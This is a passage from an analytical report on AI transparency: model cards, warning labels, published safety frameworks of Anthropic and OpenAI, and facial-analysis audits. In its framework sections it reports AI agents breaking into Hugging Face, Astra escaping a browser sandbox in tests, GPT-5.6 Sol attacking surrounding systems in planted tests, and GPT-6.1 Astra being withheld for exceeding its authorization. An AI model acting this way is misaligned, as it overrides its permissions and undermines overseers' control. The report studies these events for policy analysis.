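Later studies covered many more models but did not change any cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face in February 2026, after excluding very new models, small ones and those with fewer than two likes. It compared the top 10% by monthly downloads with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. Cards in the top group also had more code examples and more links to papers and software.

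The difference is modest. In a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular one would have the longer card about 65% of the time. The longer card also may not be what attracted the users. A well-known company has the resources to write good documentation and would draw downloads anyway, and the maintainers of a popular model may expand its card as questions come in. Scripts and applications also download models automatically, so some downloads happen without anyone reading the card. Wu and colleagues removed the most downloaded 1% of models to check for distortion, and their main results held.

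Popularity seems to have much less to do with safety documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It counted keywords from a US government list of AI risks, such as terms about information security and harmful bias. Differences in downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in these counts. The developer's identity was a better guide. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while those for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few.

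Both findings can be true if adopters respond more to help with using a model than to warnings about its risks. A developer can tell within minutes whether the sample code on a card runs, and working code may save hours. A warning about bias may not benefit the developer, because the people it protects are often someone else's customers. Consistent with this, 74% of the 32,111 cards that Liang and colleagues analyzed had a section on training, and only 17% had one on limitations.

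But the studies also compared different sets of models. Chae and colleagues looked only at models that were already very popular, so they could have missed a contrast between popular and obscure ones. Liang and colleagues' data from 2022 showed such a contrast, with 39% of the 100 most downloaded models with cards having a limitations section, more than twice the overall rate. Wu and colleagues checked 18 popular cards by hand and found that 12 had something on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, but they did not include such sections among the 31 features they compared across all the models. Adopters may therefore care somewhat more about warnings than the 500-model study suggests.

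Downstream developers and users may also have little reason to care about the warnings they get. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested the model or when it failed. Such a disclaimer doesn't help someone choose between two models if it appears on both cards. Uninformative warnings, rather than indifferent readers, could therefore explain the lack of a link between downloads and safety keywords. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a specific warning based on testing to some cards and a general disclaimer to others, then asking who had downloaded each model and for what purpose.

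### When a full card gives false reassurance

A thorough card can make a model look better than it is. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 sentiment-analysis models, which sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four people checked every card against Hugging Face's template, and the researchers ran the models on common test sets. Models with more complete cards tended to have more downloads, with a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match. Completeness was a much weaker guide to performance, with correlations mostly between 0.15 and 0.23.

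Only about 4% of these cards had any information on bias, risks and limitations, so even a relatively full card could leave out what a careful user most needed. Many also gave no performance score. Of the models whose cards did give one, about 88% scored lower when the researchers tested them. Kadasi and colleagues call this overstatement, but their evidence does not establish it, because most cards did not identify the test data and the researchers had to use other data of a similar kind. A model can score lower on tweets than on film reviews even if its developer reported the film review score accurately.

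The score on a model card is a poor guide to how well the model will perform on a user's new text. On 1,000 mostly political Reddit comments, the sentiment models averaged 0.41 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.74 on their cards. Some of this gap may arise because the people who labeled the comments often disagreed about whether a comment was positive or negative.

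Extra information can also make people follow a bad model. In an early experiment reported in *Examining correlation between trust and transparency with explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), participants who saw more about how a model reached its decisions were more influenced by it, even when its answers were totally wrong. The experiment tested explanations of individual decisions, which may affect people differently from a model card they read beforehand. Still, a card full of technical detail could also make a model seem competent.

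Other experiments do not consistently show that transparency increases trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) suggests that this is partly because studies confuse trust, which people report in questionnaires, with reliance, which is measured by how often they follow the system. In the 2021 experiment, the questionnaire answers did not match the model's measured influence. A survey asking whether model cards make people more cautious would therefore be weak evidence that they act more cautiously.

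### Warnings for ordinary users

Chatbot users have little reason to look for a model card, but the company running the chatbot can put a short warning on the screen. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test of this approach with 2,610 people. They used a sycophantic AI system, meaning one that agrees with and flatters its users too readily. Participants saw either no label or one of three: a basic notice that the system was AI, a notice that it was sycophantic, or a stronger warning about the impact of its behavior.

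The basic notice had no detectable effect. The other labels made people trust the system less, rate it as less objective and say they were less likely to return to it. These effects were small. The largest was a fall of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust, which means a random person who had seen the sycophancy label would report less trust than a random person who had seen no label about 55% of the time. People felt just as understood and cared for by the system with a label as without one, and the labels did little to reduce the influence of its advice.

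Conditions favored the warning because the label was short, was about the system people were using, and didn't have to be found in a long document. If such a label barely weakens the influence of bad advice, a sentence deep in a system card will probably do no better with the same users. Disclosure might still reduce people's exposure to the advice by making them leave, since participants said they were less likely to return. Measuring that effect would require tracking their use for weeks or months after the warning.

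The failure of the basic notice also supports the criticism of vague disclaimers, since a label changed people's opinions only when it described a particular problem. A company that reads about sycophancy in a model card can, unlike its users, choose a different model or change the instructions it gives its current one, which protects users who would have ignored a label.

### Configuring and restricting a model

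Some cards lack the information needed to use a model correctly. The cards for 23% of the sentiment models that Kadasi and colleagues checked did not explain which sentiment an output code such as "Label 0" stood for, so a firm that guessed wrong could count complaints as praise.

Safety advice may reach more developers if it is part of the instructions for use. Wu and colleagues cite the card for an early version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which describes the model as intended for use with a safety checker. If developers copy sample code, including such a filter in that code and switching it on by default might protect more people than a paragraph recommending one. Some developers would remove the filter, but they would have to decide to do so. This approach is plausible because developers seem to want code examples, but the download studies did not test it.

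Restricting how people use a downloadable model is harder. A developer can publish an *acceptable use policy*, which lists forbidden uses, but Chae and colleagues found one in the documentation of only 21% of the 500 most downloaded models. About 61% used permissive licenses, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which give everyone broad rights to use and change the model and make it hard to forbid particular uses. Alibaba has published a policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the license terms mention it. US courts have often declined to enforce terms that people could find only by following a link. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer usually can't see how they use it.

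Warnings and restrictions can also disappear as people adapt a model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the descent of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where developers often take an existing model, train it further and upload the result. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over several generations. On average, cards became shorter and relied more on templates with each adaptation. Licenses became more permissive, sometimes in breach of the original model's terms.

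Suppose that at each step developers copy a warning into the new card 70% of the time. After four steps, about 24% of the models (0.7⁴) would still have it. The loss matters less where users know which model theirs came from and read the original card. Many descendants are compressed copies of a famous model, so their users may well know its origin. The loss matters more when the origin is obscure, and Chae and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose in a standard way which other models influenced theirs. They propose a *safety card* that would list a model's ancestors, the source of its safety training and the results of tests under realistic misuse. Downstream developers could then look up the earlier warnings and act on more specific information than a disclaimer gives.

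### Readers who want the weaker model

Model cards can also help people who want to misuse models. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out that disclosure helps well-meaning users find models with good safeguards, but also helps people who want to create child sexual abuse material find models without them. The same problem arises with fraud or malware. The problem is worse because a developer can document a missing safeguard and release the model anyway. Kale and colleagues argue that disclosing safeguards works only if release depends on having them.

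Model cards currently offer limited help to both buyers and abusers. Kale and colleagues checked the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a card, and only two of those cards reported tests for this type of abuse. A model whose card reports no such tests may still have protections, so an abuser cannot identify an unprotected model just by finding the card that reports the least. More complete cards would make the search easier, because standard forms meant to help buyers notice a missing test would also help abusers notice it.

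The usual reply is that determined abusers do not need the card, because they can try several models in an afternoon or ask each other. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who already work together to get around safeguards. Keeping a weakness secret would then do little to stop them, while customers and the sites that host models would lose a warning. This reply is less convincing for casual abusers, who might never run their own tests but could exploit a weakness they read about in the card.

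Whether a model card that discloses a missing safeguard does more good than harm depends on how others respond. Suppose that 50 of 100 would-be abusers would find the unprotected model on their own, and 60 would find it with the card's help. Publishing the card increases abuse by a fifth if nobody adds the safeguard. If nobody would have added it without the card, and adding it would stop the abuse completely, publishing reduces expected abuse only if it creates a better than one-in-six chance of a fix. The developer can make a net benefit more likely by reporting a test's result without its method, and by fixing the weakness or alerting the hosting site before publishing the card. A fix does much less for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers can best deal with a missing safeguard in such a model before release, when they can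 still add it or hold the model back.

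## Published safety frameworks and the developer's own decisions

The developer alone decides whether to delay a model's release until a missing safeguard is in place, and outsiders often do not know that the model exists. A safety framework could influence that decision because the company publishes its commitments before it knows which launch they will delay. The record since May 2025 suggests that frameworks helped introduce safeguards that were manageable for developers, but Anthropic rewrote its framework when a commitment threatened to become very burdensome.

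### How publication could bind a developer

Anthropic (2026) described the original version of its framework as a set of if-then commitments when it announced the third version. The company tests each new model against its published thresholds and reports the result. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add the promised safeguards, break its promise where critics can see it, or rewrite the promise.

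Anthropic also hoped its own staff would come to treat the safeguards as requirements for a launch. Safety staff often need help from teams with other priorities, and they can cite a public promise when they ask for it.

The pressure from outside depends on whether anyone would notice a broken promise. A company that cared only about money, and could not rewrite its framework, would add a safeguard if:

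*cost of the safeguard < its benefit to the company + chance that outsiders notice a breach × cost of a noticed breach*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's safety policy requires a safeguard that costs $50 million in delays and lost sales and saves $20 million in expected lawsuits. If the policy is private, the company would skip the safeguard. If the policy is public, and a breach that outsiders notice would cost $100 million in lost customers and staff, the company would add the safeguard as long as the chance of being noticed is above 30%. Vague wording in the policy could push the chance below that. If the safeguard cost $500 million, the company would skip it even if outsiders were certain to notice.

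The company can rewrite its framework, and it will do so if the resulting criticism costs it less than the $30 million it would lose by keeping its word. It can also avoid this loss by concluding that its model is below the threshold, which is easier when test results are ambiguous. A framework therefore constrains the company more if an ambiguous result is enough to trigger the safeguards.

Writing the document also has a smaller effect, since filling in a section on risks prompts the author to think about them. Nunes and colleagues explored this effect in a 2022 qualitative study of model cards and ethical reflection. Anthropic reports that writing up its safeguards in May 2025 helped it understand the risks. A private document could have the same benefit, though authors may check the weak points more carefully if they expect critics to read their work.

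### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, the company deployed all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting model weights from opportunistic theft. The next level, ASL-3, was meant to defend against sophisticated non-state attackers.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to move a model to a higher safety level if the model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

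Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that month, fell under the second condition. The company applied ASL-3 without having established that the model needed it. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 and still kept its promise. The rule about doubtful results therefore probably mattered more here than the threshold.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check conversations for signs of misuse. Anthropic used some to block dangerous material in real time and more powerful ones to look for jailbreaks afterward. It was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which extract accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. It exempted some users from the blocking classifiers.

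The safeguards were in place at launch because Anthropic had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's most recent model before Opus 4, did not need ASL-3, but Anthropic began preparing because it expected a later model might.

Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy. This is a company's account of its own success, but it is specific and fits the sequence of events. Anthropic also had other reasons to build the classifiers, because a biological attack planned with Claude would be ruinous for the company in court and in the market. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those companies may have been keeping similar promises or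 responding to the same danger.

Opus 4 was also a fairly easy test of the policy, since Anthropic says the new safeguards placed a reasonable burden on its operations. Even so, a gap in its bioweapon filters for contractors' chats opened in the same month that ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic's public promise gave it a reason to build the filters but did not ensure that they covered every way of accessing the model.

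*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post written as news of the launch leaked, pointed out that such plans were voluntary and that the US had no binding rules for frontier AI. The current version of Anthropic's policy had taken effect only that month. A developer that can revise its terms shortly before applying them has made a weaker commitment than one that must follow terms it wrote years earlier.

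### OpenAI's High designations

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat.

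OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promised not to release such a model without strong safeguards against misuse and strong security controls.

OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It had described its preparations a month earlier, as its models approached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI revised its framework, only three months before the release, it predicted that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. It therefore knew roughly what its promise would require when it made it. The promise and the work on safeguards may have shaped each other equally.

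GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, followed in February 2026. A model reaches this level if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important security flaws. OpenAI promised more here than in biology. Besides security controls and protection against misuse, it promised safeguards against the model's own misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

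OpenAI had reasons to do much of this anyway. According to its framework, a model with High cyber capability might be able to get around the company's sandboxes and monitors, which OpenAI needs to track every other risk. OpenAI could also face lawsuits if customers used its models for hacking. Both High designations accompanied launches, so the dates do not show whether the promised safeguards delayed a product.

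### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's promise for Critical models was much more demanding. Under the 2025 text, the company had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

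On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It published that conclusion the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the designation on September 1, after Astra had escaped a browser's sandbox and taken full control of a hardened operating system in expert-led tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3.

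In September, OpenAI applied almost word for word the threshold definition it had published in April 2025, even though a narrower one would have made the launch easier. Tests of this kind are open to interpretation, so the company could have argued that Astra was only High.

The promise to halt development is harder to assess. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. This was consistent with the framework's text if the company had already "specified" adequate controls, or if failing to rule out Critical capability did not count as reaching it. OpenAI made both judgments itself. The first condition is also easy to meet, since a company can specify a safeguard before building or testing it. The framework separately requires that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI judges that too.

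At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also trained the model to refuse more attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on its other defenses to catch the rest.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If a customer is using the model through their own software, a flagged task ends. A company would not normally interrupt its paying customers, so OpenAI must have expected something worse without the safeguards, whether an attack, a lawsuit or a public breach of its framework.

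It is uncertain how much the framework contributed to OpenAI's caution, because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. After that incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the incident and Astra's possible Critical status as reasons for urgency. The measures announced on August 7 are better evidence that the framework mattered, because they came within a day of the finding and applied specifically to Astra, which was not involved in the incident. But after the incident, OpenAI would probably have been careful with a model that was better at hacking under any policy.

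OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by August 18. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to OpenAI's models nearing the top of the existing scale. The framework had little detail on what Critical safeguards should be, so there were good reasons to revise it. However, OpenAI was drafting new commitments while it was still learning how much it had to give up to keep the current ones.

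### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization. Astra had looked strong on this point in tests with planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. It never attempted an attack, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time without its production safeguards. OpenAI evidently could not assume that a good result for one version would hold for the next.

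The 2025 framework is somewhat relevant to the decision. If a model has High or Critical capability and tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must show that the safeguards would work despite that tendency. A model that exceeds its authorization might well fail this test. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's text on loss of control described desirable behavior without setting measurable thresholds. An outsider could not have used that text to predict how much unauthorized behavior would stop a launch.

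Ordinary business reasons could also explain OpenAI's decision to give up the launch. An agent that ignores its permissions is a poor product, customers could sue, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for what its agents had done in July. The decision is good evidence that a developer will give up a launch over a safety result, but only weak evidence that a published promise was the reason.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

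Anthropic faced a possible delay much longer than OpenAI's short ones, and on February 24, 2026, it dropped its pledge to stop training and deployment if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections as its own commitment. The old policy would eventually have required it to protect model weights against theft by states, but Anthropic now makes this a recommendation to the industry. It also dropped a lower threshold for automated research, which was a model that could fully replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI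 progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

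Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but uncertain results made a weak case. It also said the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report on defending model weights against the most capable states, which called this level of security "currently not possible" and said it would probably need help from national security agencies.

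*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains two further parts of the company's case. Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The pledge also gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could have forced a pause. A strict framework therefore penalizes candor especially severely, and the people who judge the test results work for the company that would have to pause.

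Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, initially disliked the change but came to see it more favorably. Their main worry was that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead.

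Some critics also felt misled. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. By the second version, this clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protections. Many readers still thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them. They add that other companies, many of which modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may now weaken their own without offering anything in return.

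Anthropic replaced the pledge with more disclosure. Besides its regular risk reports, the company promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty have found. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic expects publicity to provide much of the pressure that the old requirements did. Williams and Freund welcome the added detail but note that the company still largely evaluates itself. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

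Whether the change increased risk depends mostly on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would, which is partly why the change troubled them less than it did other critics. If they are right, the company gave up a promise it would not have kept and replaced it with information that outsiders can use. If there was a real chance of a pause, the loss could be large, but only if rivals would also have slowed down or governments would have acted on the warning.

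Anthropic's argument is strongest for safeguards that nobody can yet build. It is weaker as a case against any pause, because OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that a leading company can withstand a delay of a few weeks to some of its work. Anthropic could have kept a promise on that scale, such as a fixed delay and a public explanation whenever a model reaches a threshold without the recommended safeguards.

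Near-term risk probably changed little, since Anthropic kept the protections it already had. The difference will come with later models. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not keep up. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### How much twelve frameworks commit their authors to

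Anthropic's old framework was among the more specific ones. In a study published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for a practice the framework did not mention, to 100%, for a full and detailed commitment. A promise that the company "will" act scored higher than a statement that it "may".

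The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. Identification covers finding risks, including unfamiliar ones. Analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and how it will measure that risk. Treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and governance covers who decides and who checks. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

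| Area | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | All companies' best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted, for each criterion, the best provision found in any of the 12 frameworks. Its score would be three times the median, so the low scores are not simply the result of criteria that no AI company would promise to meet. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks and airlines. It is narrowest in analysis, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods for AI.

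The scores are imprecise because the researchers had to judge whether a passage was "partially" or "moderately" adequate, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little. They took their criteria from an earlier paper by some of the same people, so a sensible framework could score badly for taking a different approach. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Every score has a published explanation, so readers can check for favoritism.

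A low score means that a company has promised little that outsiders can check. All 12 companies scored below 25% on setting verifiable limits for how much risk they would accept. A verifiable limit might be less than a 1% chance per year of causing over $500 million in damage, but companies mostly wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risks. Most also left themselves room to decide whether to pause. In the earlier formula, such wording lowers the chance that anyone would notice a breach, which weakens the main reason to expect a public framework to change a company's conduct.

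Like the scores on the White House commitments, these scores do not show how carefully a company behaves or whether it keeps its promises. xAI was among the four highest scorers for promising to disclose its risk assessments, at 75%, yet it had released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The scoring also gave credit for having a practice regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to ever be triggered.

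AI companies' rankings change when researchers assess more than the promises in safety frameworks. Meta and Google DeepMind scored nearly the same in this study, at 21% and 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do and publish outside their frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Ambitious promises are also easier to make when a company may never have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier. Those companies may have good ideas for the leaders to copy, or they may be further from the thresholds that would make the promises hard to keep.

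Two companies weakened parts of their frameworks during the study without a clear explanation. xAI's February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, and the final version in August no longer had such thresholds. In the new version of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with a vaguer one of substantial acceleration. It also added a provision allowing it to justify a deployment on the grounds that its model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Several other frameworks have similar provisions, so if one company lowers its standards, others gain a reason to lower theirs.

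xAI's change is the clearest sign that a framework can fail at the moment it is supposed to work. The company may have had a good technical reason to remove the thresholds, but it did not give one. Anthropic's revision six months later came with a long public defense, which at least gave critics an argument to answer. Anthropic has continued to revise its text and reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 8. Frequent changes can fix mistakes, but outsiders then need a good changelog to know which promises applied to which model.

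### What publication adds to an internal policy

A company could put the same thresholds, tests and safeguards in a private policy and tell its staff to follow it. Anthropic's account of its classifiers is evidence that having a policy helped, but it does not separate the effect of the policy from the effect of publishing it. Comparing developers with and without public frameworks would not isolate the effect of publishing either. Stelling and colleagues list Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral among the developers that had not published one, and these companies differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in many other ways.

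An auditor with inside access could check whether Anthropic meets the public safety goals in its Roadmap on time more often than private goals of similar difficulty and importance. If it does, publicity would be a likely reason, but the auditor would have to account for the fact that Anthropic might publish only the goals it expects to meet.

The best evidence so far that publication matters comes from 2026, when outsiders could use published frameworks to scrutinize developers' decisions. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, anyone could look up the definition and the promise to halt, then ask why some work on Astra had continued. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge, critics could compare the two versions line by line. A company can drop a private promise without this scrutiny and faces no fine for breaking one, but California can now penalize a large developer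 that violates its own published framework.

Publishing a safety framework probably makes a developer more likely to add a safeguard that reduces sales or delays its work by a few weeks. Publication has not been enough to hold a company to a promise that could stop its work for much longer. It may even lead companies to promise less, since lawyers who expect a framework to be used as evidence will prefer "may" to "will". A private policy can make firmer commitments, but only people inside the company would know if it was ignored.

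## Scrutiny by researchers, auditors and the press

Critics can hold a developer to a published claim only if someone checks it. A researcher or journalist compares the claim with the evidence, finds a gap and publicizes it. The developer may then correct the model, which lowers risk directly, correct the document, which helps only if someone acts on it, or do neither. The best-measured case in AI is from facial analysis in 2018, when outsiders also had to produce the original disclosure.

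### Gender Shades

In May 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, that classified faces in photographs as male or female. The photo collections normally used for such tests contained mostly men and lighter-skinned people, so a program could score well overall while failing often on other groups. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photos of members of parliament from several countries, of whom 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. They counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

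According to MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Gender Shades*, programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ misclassified the gender of between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time. The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* reported that Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.5%, close to IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% and IBM's was 0.3%.

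The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times covered the results on February 9, 2018, and the published paper named all three. The companies had about seven weeks to prepare a response before the coverage, and afterward each could see how its rivals had done.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women and how long each company took to release a new version after the December notice.

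| Company | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 | Days to new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 66 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 189 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 190 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | – |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | – |

All three named companies released better software within seven months. Their programs still made the most errors on darker-skinned women, but their average error rate for that group was about 8%, compared with 27% for Kairos and Amazon. The updates did not reduce accuracy for any other group, and overall accuracy rose.

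The comparison is not a true difference-in-differences because nobody tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% that year, for example, it would have improved as much as IBM without any publicity. IBM and Microsoft provided stronger evidence by referring to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Megvii improved the most, but its motives are less clear because it said little about the study in English.

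Being named in Gender Shades seems to have mattered more than being named in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where previously ranked companies scored about the same as newcomers. Gender Shades showed customers that a product did not work and that a rival might fix its own version first, whereas a low transparency score shows them that a company is secretive.

IBM's response also shows why someone needed to repeat the test. The company ran its own version of the study on its new software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. Both figures may be accurate, but IBM's would have badly misled a customer who used every answer.

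Gender Shades did not depend on the companies publishing anything, because the researchers used the products as any paying developer could. It is therefore good evidence for independent testing and public naming, but much weaker evidence that a company's own model card would have the same effect.

### What later audits found

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, which no previous audit had covered, on photos of 80 celebrities in October 2019. For gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 19 at Clarifai and 0.5 at Amazon, which had released a new version after the 2018 follow-up. Publicity appears to have led Amazon to improve, as it had the first three companies.

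The results were much worse when the same programs estimated age. Microsoft and Amazon each had a gap of about 29 points, while Clarifai's was 11. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks where auditors have embarrassed them. The researchers had no earlier figures for age, so the gaps could have been shrinking, but the audited companies had not solved the problem across their products.

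A good score on a well-known test can also become a poor measure of accuracy. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) points out that companies may have trained later versions of their systems on the Gender Shades photos. Tests on new faces reduce this problem. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024), Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues used photos of 6,579 cricketers from eight countries. Face++ was up to 38.5 points less accurate on women than on men for players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. For players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, the largest gap was 10 points. Some of the photos had added noise or face masks, so these maximums are not directly comparable with the 2018 results. Still, Face++, which had improved the most after Gender Shades, had not become reliable for women everywhere.

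Gender Shades clearly changed the products in the near term, but nobody measured whether it reduced harm. Much of the concern about facial analysis involves police matching a face to a suspect, which is a different task from the gender classification that Gender Shades tested. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that in tests by NIST, the US standards agency, false matches were many times more common for some demographic groups than for others. Raji and colleagues add that classifying people by gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the program works as intended.

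### Late and missing system cards

System cards give reviewers something to check without running every test themselves. In 2025, critics had to start by asking for a card because several developers had not published one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro freely available on March 25, 2025, without any safety results. Its head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release experimental. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that Google appeared to have broken promises to the US government and at an international summit by not publishing a model card. Google published a six-page card a week later. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, this first version did not mention outside testers. On April 28, Google added that outside testers had been involved, but did not name them.

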